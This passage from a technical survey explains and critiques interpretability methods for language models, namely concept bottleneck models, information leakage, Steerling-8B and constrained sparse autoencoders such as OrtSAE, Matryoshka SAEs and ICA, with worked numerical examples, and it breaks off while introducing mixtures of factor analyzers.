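Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, automated the labelling. They built text classifiers for four datasets: film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news stories (AGnews) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). They had ChatGPT list typical concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They then used a sentence embedding model to turn each text and each concept into a vector, and scored every text against every concept by the dot product of their vectors. This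 took less than two hours for the largest datasets, whereas asking a language model about each pair would have required up to 267 million queries.

The researchers then corrected the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it was negative, or if ChatGPT had listed the concept under a different class from the text's. They trained the language model RoBERTa, with a bottleneck layer on top, to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, they set negative coordinates to zero and fitted a linear classifier with few non-zero weights. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each method classified correctly.

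| Method | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Earlier bottleneck methods | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With corrected scores, adding the bottleneck reduces accuracy very little, but the correction uses each review's correct class label. For example, if a positive Yelp review complains about the price and ChatGPT listed "Overpriced" as a concept for negative reviews, the rule sets the review's "Overpriced" score to zero. The coordinate is therefore trained to represent something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", and some of the gain in accuracy may come from the class information added to the concept scores.

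Human raters mostly found the coordinates meaningful. They saw each concept's name with the texts that activated it most and rated how well the two matched. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the earlier methods, although the new and earlier methods both scored 3.47 on film reviews. The comparison partly reflects the amount of training data, because the researchers reimplemented the earlier methods and could afford concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset to train them.

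Removing the coordinate for the concept "Overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 per cent of these reviews as complaining about high prices. The other reviews may include some complaints that this second model missed, but the coordinate may also have picked up general dissatisfaction, as we would expect from the corrected labels.

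### Information leakage

Researchers use the term information leakage for cases where a named coordinate encodes information beyond the concept it is named for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" coordinate that also encodes gender. The numerical value of the coordinate's contribution to the output is still correct, but anyone who attributes that contribution to sports alone will draw the wrong conclusion.

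*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to soft labels, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose four reviews all mention the price, two of them positive and two negative. The true label for "mentions the price" is 1 for all four, so it gives no information about sentiment. If the soft label is 0.9 for the negative reviews and 0.7 for the positive ones, it fully determines the sentiment, which is 1 bit of information.

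*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ tells us more about the final answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. In the example, it is 1 bit on the left and 0 bits on the right. Inter-concept leakage occurs when one concept's coordinate provides more information about another concept than the true labels do.

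*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages both kinds of excess information over all concepts. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a whole vector instead of one number, scored 0.098. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses the bottleneck. These figures come from one training run per design.

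Measurements of leakage are also uncertain, because mutual information has to be estimated from data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used for the estimate. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage.

One remedy is to round every coordinate to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a hard bottleneck. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the information about sentiment is lost. Another remedy is to train the final classifier on the true concept labels, so that it cannot learn a code hidden in the decimals. Neither would help with the corrected labels of Sun and colleagues, because those labels already contain the class information. Stricter bottlenecks can also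 reduce accuracy if the concept list leaves out something the task needs.

### Generating text

A short list of concepts isn't enough to generate text, so Sun and colleagues gave their text generator a second layer alongside the bottleneck. Its unnamed coordinates can encode any other information the model needs. The final linear layer uses both layers to score possible next tokens. However, the unnamed coordinates might also encode the concepts. The final layer could then rely on the unnamed coordinates alone, and changing the named ones would have no effect on the text.

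The researchers prevented this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposite goals. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed coordinates, while the unnamed layer tries to make the classifier's probabilities $p_k$ equal. The full loss is

$$L = L_c + L_t + L_d + \sum_k p_k\log p_k + \lambda R(W)$$

$L_c$ trains the bottleneck to detect the right concept, $L_t$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and $L_d$ trains the adversarial classifier. The sum trains the unnamed layer. With two concepts, the sum is −0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and reaches its minimum of −0.69 when both are 0.5. The last term keeps most of the weights $W$ between named coordinates and tokens near zero.

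They trained this model from Llama3-8B, using each dataset's class labels as the concepts. To steer it, they set one named coordinate to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured fluency by perplexity under the original Llama3-8B, where lower is better. The success rate from random guessing is one divided by the number of classes.

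| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, with adversarial step (%) | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Steering success, without it (%) | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Guessing (%) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Perplexity, with adversarial step | 116 | 13 | 18 | 38 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B | 85 | 7 | 13 | 42 |

The adversarial step makes steering more reliable. The bottleneck also detected concepts almost as accurately as a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned for that task, within 1 percentage point on every dataset. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity unimportant because the perplexity of disfluent text can reach about 500. However, perplexity roughly doubled on Yelp.

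The paper gives no steering score for the ordinary model, so we can't tell whether a bottleneck steers better than prompting or adding a difference-in-means vector. The experiment also used at most 14 concepts, and keeping 14 concepts out of the unnamed coordinates is much easier than keeping out thousands.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has far more named concepts and includes them from the start of training. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

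Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, built its list of concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages with about 500 million short phrases. They grouped similar phrases, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the entire training corpus with these concepts.

They checked a sample of concepts with human annotators, who saw only the words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. Raters then scored possible names for 34 concepts. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and the names of similar concepts 2.72. The automatic names therefore describe the labelled passages well, but this study did not test what the model's own coordinates encode.

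In the model, each named concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the final activation $h$. Unnamed concepts have vectors $U_j$ and strengths $u_j$. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* puts their number at about 100,000. Whatever the concepts don't account for goes into a residual $\varepsilon$:

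$$h = \sum_i k_iK_i + \sum_j u_jU_j + \varepsilon$$

Suppose $h$ is (2, 1), the named concepts add up to (1.8, 0) and the unnamed ones to (0, 0.5). The residual is then (0.2, 0.5). If the output vector for "goal" is (1, 1), its score of 3 splits into 1.8 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.7 from the residual.

Guide Labs emphasises that this split is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors. If the named concepts added up to (−1.8, 0) instead, the residual would become (3.8, 0.5) and the score would still be 3. The split is meaningful only if training makes the named vectors match their names and keeps the residual small.

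Several parts of the training work towards this. The concept labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its strengths at the masked tokens $t$ into the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_{c,t})$$

Strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The concept loss compares this probability with the label. Training randomly removes the residual on some steps to discourage reliance on it. Another loss trains the unnamed part to match what remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. A further loss penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts.

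Training also addresses leakage directly by having the model predict from the true concept labels at first, instead of from its own estimated strengths, so it can't encode extra information in those estimates. The share of training steps that use the true labels gradually falls. The model could therefore still leak information later, and the covariance penalty would only detect linear overlap between the two parts.

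### How much of Steerling-8B is interpretable?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88 per cent of the magnitude of contributions to a token's score, and the residual for 12 per cent. The figure for concepts combines named and unnamed ones, so it doesn't show how much the score depends on the named ones. Someone has to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, as with SAE features. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* is therefore misleading when it describes an architecture that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

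A model could get a concept loss close to the reported 0.002 without using the text at all, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In the developers' test of their labelling model, passages had about 8.3 concepts each. At that rate, a model that always gave each of the 33,732 concepts the same probability, 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. The comparison is rough, because the number of concepts per passage may differ in the data used to measure the reported loss. The loss fell as the developers trained larger models, but an AUROC would show much more clearly how well this model detects concepts.

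Better evidence that the vectors match their names comes from the tokens whose scores each concept vector raises most. The developers had a language model rate how well these tokens fitted the concept's name. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5, although training did not directly reward this match.

The design still has superposition, because its 33,732 vectors have to share a space of several thousand dimensions. Madsen and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it "sidesteps superposition by construction". The model's advantage is that its vectors are known, whereas an SAE has to infer them.

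It is uncertain how much the concept module reduces performance. The developers trained smaller models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of compute, and conclude that the reduction is small and fixed. But the module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are unusually disadvantaged. The fitted curves even imply that, with unlimited compute, models with the module would predict text better than those without it. Madsen and colleagues' fits did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). To measure the module's effect at this size, they would need to compare Steerling-8B with the same model trained without the module.

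Comparisons with other companies' models can't isolate how much performance the concept bottleneck sacrifices either, because the training data and architecture also differ. Guide Labs, the model's developer, reports an average benchmark score within about 10 per cent of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its *Steerling-8B* also reports that the model beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across seven benchmarks.

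Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards. The developers argue that this is more reliable than steering with a probe or an SAE because the model itself uses the vector. However, the design guarantees this use only in the concept module, which comes after the last layer. Experiments are needed to test whether the vector has the intended meaning in earlier layers.

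An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested whether several methods, including setting Steerling-8B's concept strengths to chosen values, could correct language models' errors. It concludes that such methods cannot, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The study describes all 33,732 of the model's concepts as medical, but according to Madsen and colleagues only about 8 per cent are.

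### Bottlenecks and SAEs as cones

Concept bottlenecks start from names and SAEs from unlabelled activations, but both represent an activation by a list of concept strengths that can't be negative. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use this to compare them. If the concept vectors are $d_1, \dots, d_n$, all the combinations with non-negative strengths form a cone:

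$$C = \Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i d_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains (2, 1), which is their sum. It doesn't contain (0, 1), because that would require a strength of −1 for (1, 0). On this view, training a bottleneck fits the cone to labels, while training an SAE fits it to reconstruct activations with few active features.

This suggests a test for SAEs. If an SAE has found concepts that people recognise, a few of its vectors should combine to give each of the bottleneck's vectors $v_i$. Rocchi and colleagues look for non-negative strengths that bring the combination $\hat v_i$ as close as possible to $v_i$, with a penalty on their sum. Their coverage score is then

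$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i\lVert \hat v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

The researchers also measured alignment, the average correlation between each SAE feature and its closest bottleneck concepts, in both direction and activity. A third score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's strengths that a linear map can predict from the SAE's strengths. They tested image models, not language models, and compared trained SAEs with untrained random ones. Each cell gives the trained SAE's score, then the random one's.

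| Image model and dataset | Coverage | Alignment | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.32 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.77 / 0.27 |

Random SAEs have much higher coverage, so the score that follows most directly from the cone picture fails its basic check. For example, non-negative combinations of the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) produce every point in the plane, so these vectors can cover any concept there without being learned from data. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading all the scores together.

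Trained SAEs do better on the other two scores, most clearly on ImageNet. But a high $R^2$ only shows that the SAE's features together contain the information, which may be spread over many of them. On the bird images, even random features predicted most of the variation. The low alignment scores show that few individual features match a named concept closely.

Another weakness of coverage and the directional part of alignment is that they compare two different kinds of vector. In this test, the bottleneck's vectors are used to detect concepts, while the SAE's dictionary vectors are added up to rebuild an activation. By Yao and colleagues' argument, the angle between these two kinds of vector depends on the coordinates. Steerling-8B would allow a fairer comparison, because its named vectors $K_i$ add up to an activation, as an SAE's dictionary vectors do.

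## Geometric constraints on a learned dictionary

GeoLAN and concept bottlenecks require training the language model. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and add a geometric assumption to the dictionary they learn from its activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with very different dictionaries can have about the same loss, so an extra constraint can help researchers choose between them.

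### Pushing dictionary vectors apart

One such assumption is that the dictionary vectors should be nearly perpendicular. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) repeats the argument that an SAE without this constraint may miss the true features, because there are infinitely many ways to split an activation into a sum.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added the assumption to the training loss. (The same group later compared SAEs with random baselines.) At each step, training divides the features at random into $K$ groups $C_k$, finds each dictionary vector's most similar neighbour within its group, and penalises the squared cosine:

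$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\, j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

The groups save computation because comparing all 65,536 features with one another would take about two billion cosines per step. The main experiments used eight groups and a penalty weight of 0.25.

When a group has only two features, the penalty is $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and have a penalty of 0.64. Increasing the angle to 60 degrees reduces the penalty to 0.25, and at 90 degrees it is zero. The penalty's gradient with respect to $\theta$ is steepest at 45 degrees and zero at 0 degrees, so the penalty alone can't separate two exact duplicates.

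This also discourages absorption. In the earlier example, "starts with L" was (1, 0), "lion" was (0, 1), and an SAE could activate one fewer feature by turning its "lion" vector towards (1, 1). That vector has a cosine of 0.71 with "starts with L", so the penalty is now 0.5. If training turns it back to (0, 1), the SAE again needs both the general feature and the "lion" feature to reconstruct the word.

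Korznikov and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active features per token. The absorption rate was 0.17, or 65 per cent, lower than with a plain BatchTopK SAE. The reconstructions explained slightly less variance, but the model predicted text equally well from them. Automatic explanations were about as accurate as with the plain SAE. Computing the penalty at every fifth step made training take 4 to 11 per cent longer.

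Using more and smaller groups weakens the constraint, because a vector's closest neighbour is less likely to be in its group. Going from 4 groups to 64 raised the average cosine between nearest neighbours from 0.10 to 0.20, and absorption from about 0.15 to 0.20. This suggests that the angles affect absorption. However, both absorption rates are above the 0.09 that the headline result implies, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

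The OrtSAE abstract's claim of "9% more distinct features" is misleading. Nine per cent of OrtSAE's features had a cosine below 0.2 with every feature of the plain SAE, while 1.5 per cent of the plain SAE's features had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE feature. But a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would almost certainly meet this criterion too, because its cosine with any given feature has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the result doesn't show whether the distinct features represent new concepts or noise.

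The penalty also treats all pairs alike, as *MetaSAEs* (2026) and *C²R* (2026) point out. *MetaSAEs* instead penalises features that can be rebuilt from a few simpler vectors. *C²R* scales its penalty by how active the features are, to avoid destroying rare ones.

A more basic problem is that two overlapping dictionary vectors need not interfere. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that an SAE can also compensate for overlap through its thresholds or its encoder. For example, the earlier dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) can be paired with the encoder vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3). Each encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its own dictionary vector and 0 with the other, so the SAE recovers both strengths exactly despite the cosine of 0.8. An invertible change of coordinates preserves these dot products if the encoder changes to match, but it can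 change the angle that OrtSAE penalises.

### General features before specific ones

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption through the order of the features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to work as a dictionary on their own. If $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features, the loss is

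$$L = \sum_{m\in\{2048,\,6144,\,14336,\,30720,\,65536\}}\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert^2$$

plus a standard term that revives dead features. Early features take part in every reconstruction, so they have to be widely useful.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the feature "starts with L", and the feature "lion" is added in a larger one. The activation for the word "lion" is (1, 1). If "starts with L" is inactive on this word, the smallest dictionary outputs (0, 0) and its squared error is 2. If the feature is active at strength 1, the error is 1. The loss now rises when the general feature fails to activate on "lion", even if a later feature compensates.

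With 40 active features per token on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a plain BatchTopK SAE. It usually needed only one feature per first letter, while the plain SAE needed three. It was slightly less accurate, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72. Bussmann and colleagues report that training took about 50 per cent longer, although Korznikov and colleagues measured an increase of only 15 per cent. On most tests, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

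Korznikov and colleagues compared the two constraints directly. The table gives results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, then layer 20 of Llama-3-8B. Composition is the merging of separate concepts, such as "red" and "square", into one feature. To measure it, the researchers trained a second SAE to rebuild each dictionary vector from about four simpler ones. A lower score means the second SAE was less successful. The last row gives results from a test of whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier, for example one that has learned to tell nurses from other professions by gender.

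| Measure | Plain SAE | OrtSAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.843 / 0.769 | 0.836 / 0.762 | 0.811 / 0.722 |
| Cosine with nearest neighbour | 0.354 / 0.327 | 0.112 / 0.107 | 0.148 / 0.149 |
| Composition | 0.490 / 0.461 | 0.340 / 0.316 | 0.349 / 0.323 |
| Absorption | 0.220 / 0.148 | 0.095 / 0.070 | 0.015 / 0.022 |
| Bias removal (higher is better) | 0.308 / 0.103 | 0.322 / 0.151 | 0.385 / 0.191 |

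OrtSAE's vectors are closer to perpendicular than the Matryoshka SAE's, but OrtSAE has three to six times as much absorption, so near-orthogonality is not enough to prevent it. This agrees with the theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) that separate parent and child features are unstable in an optimal sparse dictionary at every angle except perfect alignment. Absorption removes the instability by making the two features mutually exclusive.

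The nested losses cause feature hedging, in which a small dictionary merges correlated concepts. If a fifth of the words that start with L are "lion", the smallest dictionary in the example reconstructs best on average with the vector (1, 0.2), which mixes some of "lion" into the general "starts with L" feature. Accuracy also trades off against absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, the model predicted text from the reconstructions about as well as with a plain SAE, but absorption increased. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

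Other designs build parents and children into the SAE itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each top-level feature its own low-level features. It also trains the top level to reconstruct activations on its own, so that a parent has a meaning beyond selecting its children. It cites the causal separability of Park and colleagues as a reason to make each top-level encoder vector perpendicular to the dictionary vectors of the other top-level features. The encoder in the example above satisfied this condition. The paper reports better reconstruction than a standard SAE, and far fewer dead features when it added the perpendicularity term.

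*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an encoder that selects features one at a time instead of computing all their strengths at once. After each selection, it subtracts that feature's contribution, so the next feature describes only what is left. If the activation is (3, 1) and the encoder first selects (1, 0) at strength 3, the remainder is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the selected vector. Features at different levels tend to be perpendicular, while features at the same level can overlap. This is close to the hierarchy that Park and colleagues proposed, in which the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal".

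### Independent coordinates

Independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens the activations and then rotates them, assumes that the strengths of different concepts vary independently. To choose the rotation, which whitening leaves open, it needs a measure of how far the values along an axis are from a bell curve. One such measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large for values that are mostly near zero with a few extremes:

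$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\bar z)^4]}{\mathrm{Var}(z)^2} - 3$$

Suppose two independent concepts are each absent 90 per cent of the time and otherwise have a strength of $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability. Each has variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 7. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes the concepts, which leaves the variance along each axis at 1 but lowers the excess kurtosis to 3.5. Searching for the axes along which the values are least bell-shaped therefore recovers the original concepts.

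ICA returns two vectors for each component. If $K$ is the whitening matrix and $W$ the rotation, each row of $R = WK$ measures one component, and the matching column of $R^{-1}$ changes it. If the data has covariance $\Sigma$, then $R^{-1} = \Sigma R^{T}$, so multiplying a measuring vector by the covariance gives the steering vector. In the example with two groups of points, the same multiplication turned the classifier into the difference in means.

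Liu and Han had to adapt the standard algorithm, FastICA, to language models. A few tokens have extremely long activations, so they rescaled every activation to length 1. The algorithm normally rejects a layer if a single component fails to settle, so they accepted layers in which 95 per cent of the components had settled and marked the remaining components as unstable. With both changes, FastICA worked on 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers instead of 2. They used fewer components on difficult layers.

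They then drew 50 components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B and tried to describe them. Annotators gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label and found 8 unclear. A second expert tested the 127 labels on new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not. For instance, a component for the word "after" had a score of −22.7 in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". (ICA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so a large negative score counts as active.) The expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show whether they are easier to interpret than SAE features.

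Some of this clarity may come from favouring narrow patterns. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needed to respond as it did in the full text. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Searching for extreme values may therefore favour particular words and phrases over broader ideas such as a document's topic.

The comparison with public SAEs used two tests. The first was sparse probing, where a classifier predicts a label from a few components or features. ICA roughly matched the SAEs and clearly beat principal components, which shows that the rotation matters. On one layer of Gemma, it also outperformed Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their smaller dictionaries. The second test deletes the features most associated with one news topic and checks whether classifiers for the other topics still work. ICA's lead on this test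 disappeared as more features were deleted, and Liu and Han warn that the test is sensitive to its settings.

ICA can find at most one component per dimension, which limits it to 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, while the public SAE in the comparison has about 16,000 features. If a model stores five concepts as a pentagon in a plane, ICA returns two axes and can't separate all five. Some versions of ICA allow more components than dimensions, and Liu and Han suggest trying them next.

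### The encoder limits the shape of a concept

All these methods still have to decide when a feature is active, and that decision limits which concepts they can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the encoder as a linear map that gives each feature a score, followed by a projection of the list of scores $v$ onto the nearest point in an allowed set $S$:

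$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert \pi - v\rVert^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all lists without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. The scores (3, −1, 2) therefore become (3, 0, 2) under ReLU and (3, 0, 0) under TopK with $k = 1$.

A ReLU feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK feature must also have one of the k highest scores to be active. Hindupur and colleagues show that the region where a TopK feature is active is a union of pyramid-shaped wedges, which suits concepts that differ in angle.

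Suppose one concept has activations from (1, 0) to (3, 0), another has activations from (0, 1) to (0, 3), and a third lies between them at (0.71, 0.71). No straight line separates the third from the other two, because it lies on a line segment that connects them. A single ReLU feature therefore can't isolate it. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and unit encoder vectors along the three directions can, because it keeps only the feature with the highest score. At (0.71, 0.71), the third feature scores 1 and the other two score 0.71. At (3, 0), the third feature scores 2.1 and the first scores 3. However, this SAE can't separate two concepts that lie along the same direction and differ only in length.

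The number of dimensions a concept needs is another constraint. Hindupur and colleagues contrast truth, which they treat as a single direction, with the days of the week, which form a circle in a plane. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every token, so it may have too few for one concept or too many for another. BatchTopK, which OrtSAE and the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma use, lets the number vary between tokens. ReLU does too, but it still needs a flat boundary. The researchers designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems, and report that it finds concepts that the standard designs miss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines whether SAEs can recover curves.

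### Tidiness by construction

The main objection to these constraints is that they can create the structure that researchers then report. Suppose a model encodes two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A dictionary with the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct both perfectly, because the second concept is 0.8 times one vector plus 0.6 times the other. Reconstruction error therefore can't show that the model's own directions aren't perpendicular, or that (0, 1) matches neither concept.

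A score is therefore weak evidence for a constraint that optimises it. The low cosines between OrtSAE's dictionary vectors show that its penalty worked, but random vectors would do slightly better, with an average cosine of about 0.09 between nearest neighbours. The high kurtosis of ICA components is also expected, because ICA optimises for it. Composition scores have a similar problem. *Tree SAE* measures composition by the cosine between dictionary vectors, which is almost exactly what OrtSAE minimises. Another version uses a second SAE to rebuild the dictionary vectors from simpler parts. OrtSAE optimises this score less directly, but random vectors should also be hard to rebuild because they have no simpler parts in common.

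The absorption rate is a better test because it compares the features with a direction that a separate linear probe finds in the raw activations. The constraint does not affect that probe. Bias removal and the deletion test also use labelled concepts that were not used to train the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs improved on plain SAEs on all three tests, which is the best evidence that a constraint can help. OrtSAE reduced absorption and improved bias removal, but its gains on the deletion test were modest. It was no better than a plain SAE on sparse probing or on *RAVEL*, the test of swapping one attribute of a city.

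Bussmann and colleagues generated artificial data from 20 features arranged in a tree. The Matryoshka SAE recovered these features almost perfectly, while a plain SAE showed absorption, but the data had exactly the kind of hierarchy that the method assumes. The strictest test uses a trained network whose features are already known. Their only test of this kind used models trained on chess and Othello, where the rules define the features of the board. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage there, doing about as well as other designs when few features were active and somewhat worse when many were. The researchers suggest that the small size of the chess model explains the decline.

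Reproducibility is another safeguard, since a feature that belongs to the model should reappear when the dictionary or the training data change. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, however, reports that larger SAEs on two embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Bussmann and colleagues report whether their constrained dictionaries agree across random seeds. Agreement across seeds would not be enough, because a strong constraint could impose the same artefact in every run. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be stronger evidence. Liu and Han found that most ICA components had a moderately similar SAE feature, with some cosine similarities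 as high as 0.75. In the examples they checked, the closest matches were active on the same tokens, while the SAE features nearest to the least similar components were inactive.

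## Dividing the space into regions: mixtures of factor analyzers

The constrained dictionaries in the previous section still use the same direction for a feature everywhere in activation space. But a direction that separates football from politics might be meaningful only near the word "National". Shafran and colleagues allow for this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. Training it requires no labels. Ghahramani and Hinton described the model in 1996. According to *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012), it is usually used to approximate curved data with locally flat pieces.

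### A centre, a few directions and noise

An MFA is a recipe for generating activations. It picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, starts at that region's centre $\mu_k$, moves a random distance along each of the region's local directions, and adds some noise to every coordinate:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

The columns of $W_k$ are the local directions, ten per region in the large models that Shafran and colleagues trained. The vector $z$ contains an independent standard normal draw for each direction. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent across coordinates, and its diagonal covariance matrix $\Psi$ is the same for every region. The activations from region $k$ therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^{T} + \Psi$.

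Training adjusts all these quantities by gradient descent to make the observed activations as likely as possible. If $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, C)$ is the Gaussian density at $x$, the loss over $N$ activations is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x_n\mid\mu_k, C_k)$$

To assign a new activation to regions, the model uses Bayes' theorem. The responsibility of region $k$ is the probability that this region produced the activation:

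$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

Suppose a plane has two equally common regions, with centres at (2, 1) and (7, 4). Each has the single local direction (3, 0), and the noise has variance 1 in both coordinates, so both covariance matrices are diag(10, 1). The activation (7, 1) is closer to (7, 4), at a distance of 3, than to (2, 1), at a distance of 5. But the region around (2, 1) has a responsibility of 0.96 for it, because the activation differs from (2, 1) only horizontally, where both regions have variance 10, and from (7, 4) only vertically, where both have variance 1.

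The model then estimates where the activation lies within each region:

$$\hat z_k = W_k^{T}C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

For the region around (2, 1), this is 3 × 5/10 = 1.5. The local offset is 1.5 × (3, 0) = (4.5, 0), and the centre plus the offset is (6.5, 1). The model attributes the missing 0.5 to noise. The full reconstruction weights each region's version by its responsibility:

$$x \approx \sum_k r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k\hat z_k)$$

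In the example, this gives (6.52, 1.11). When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the activation is one centre plus one local offset.

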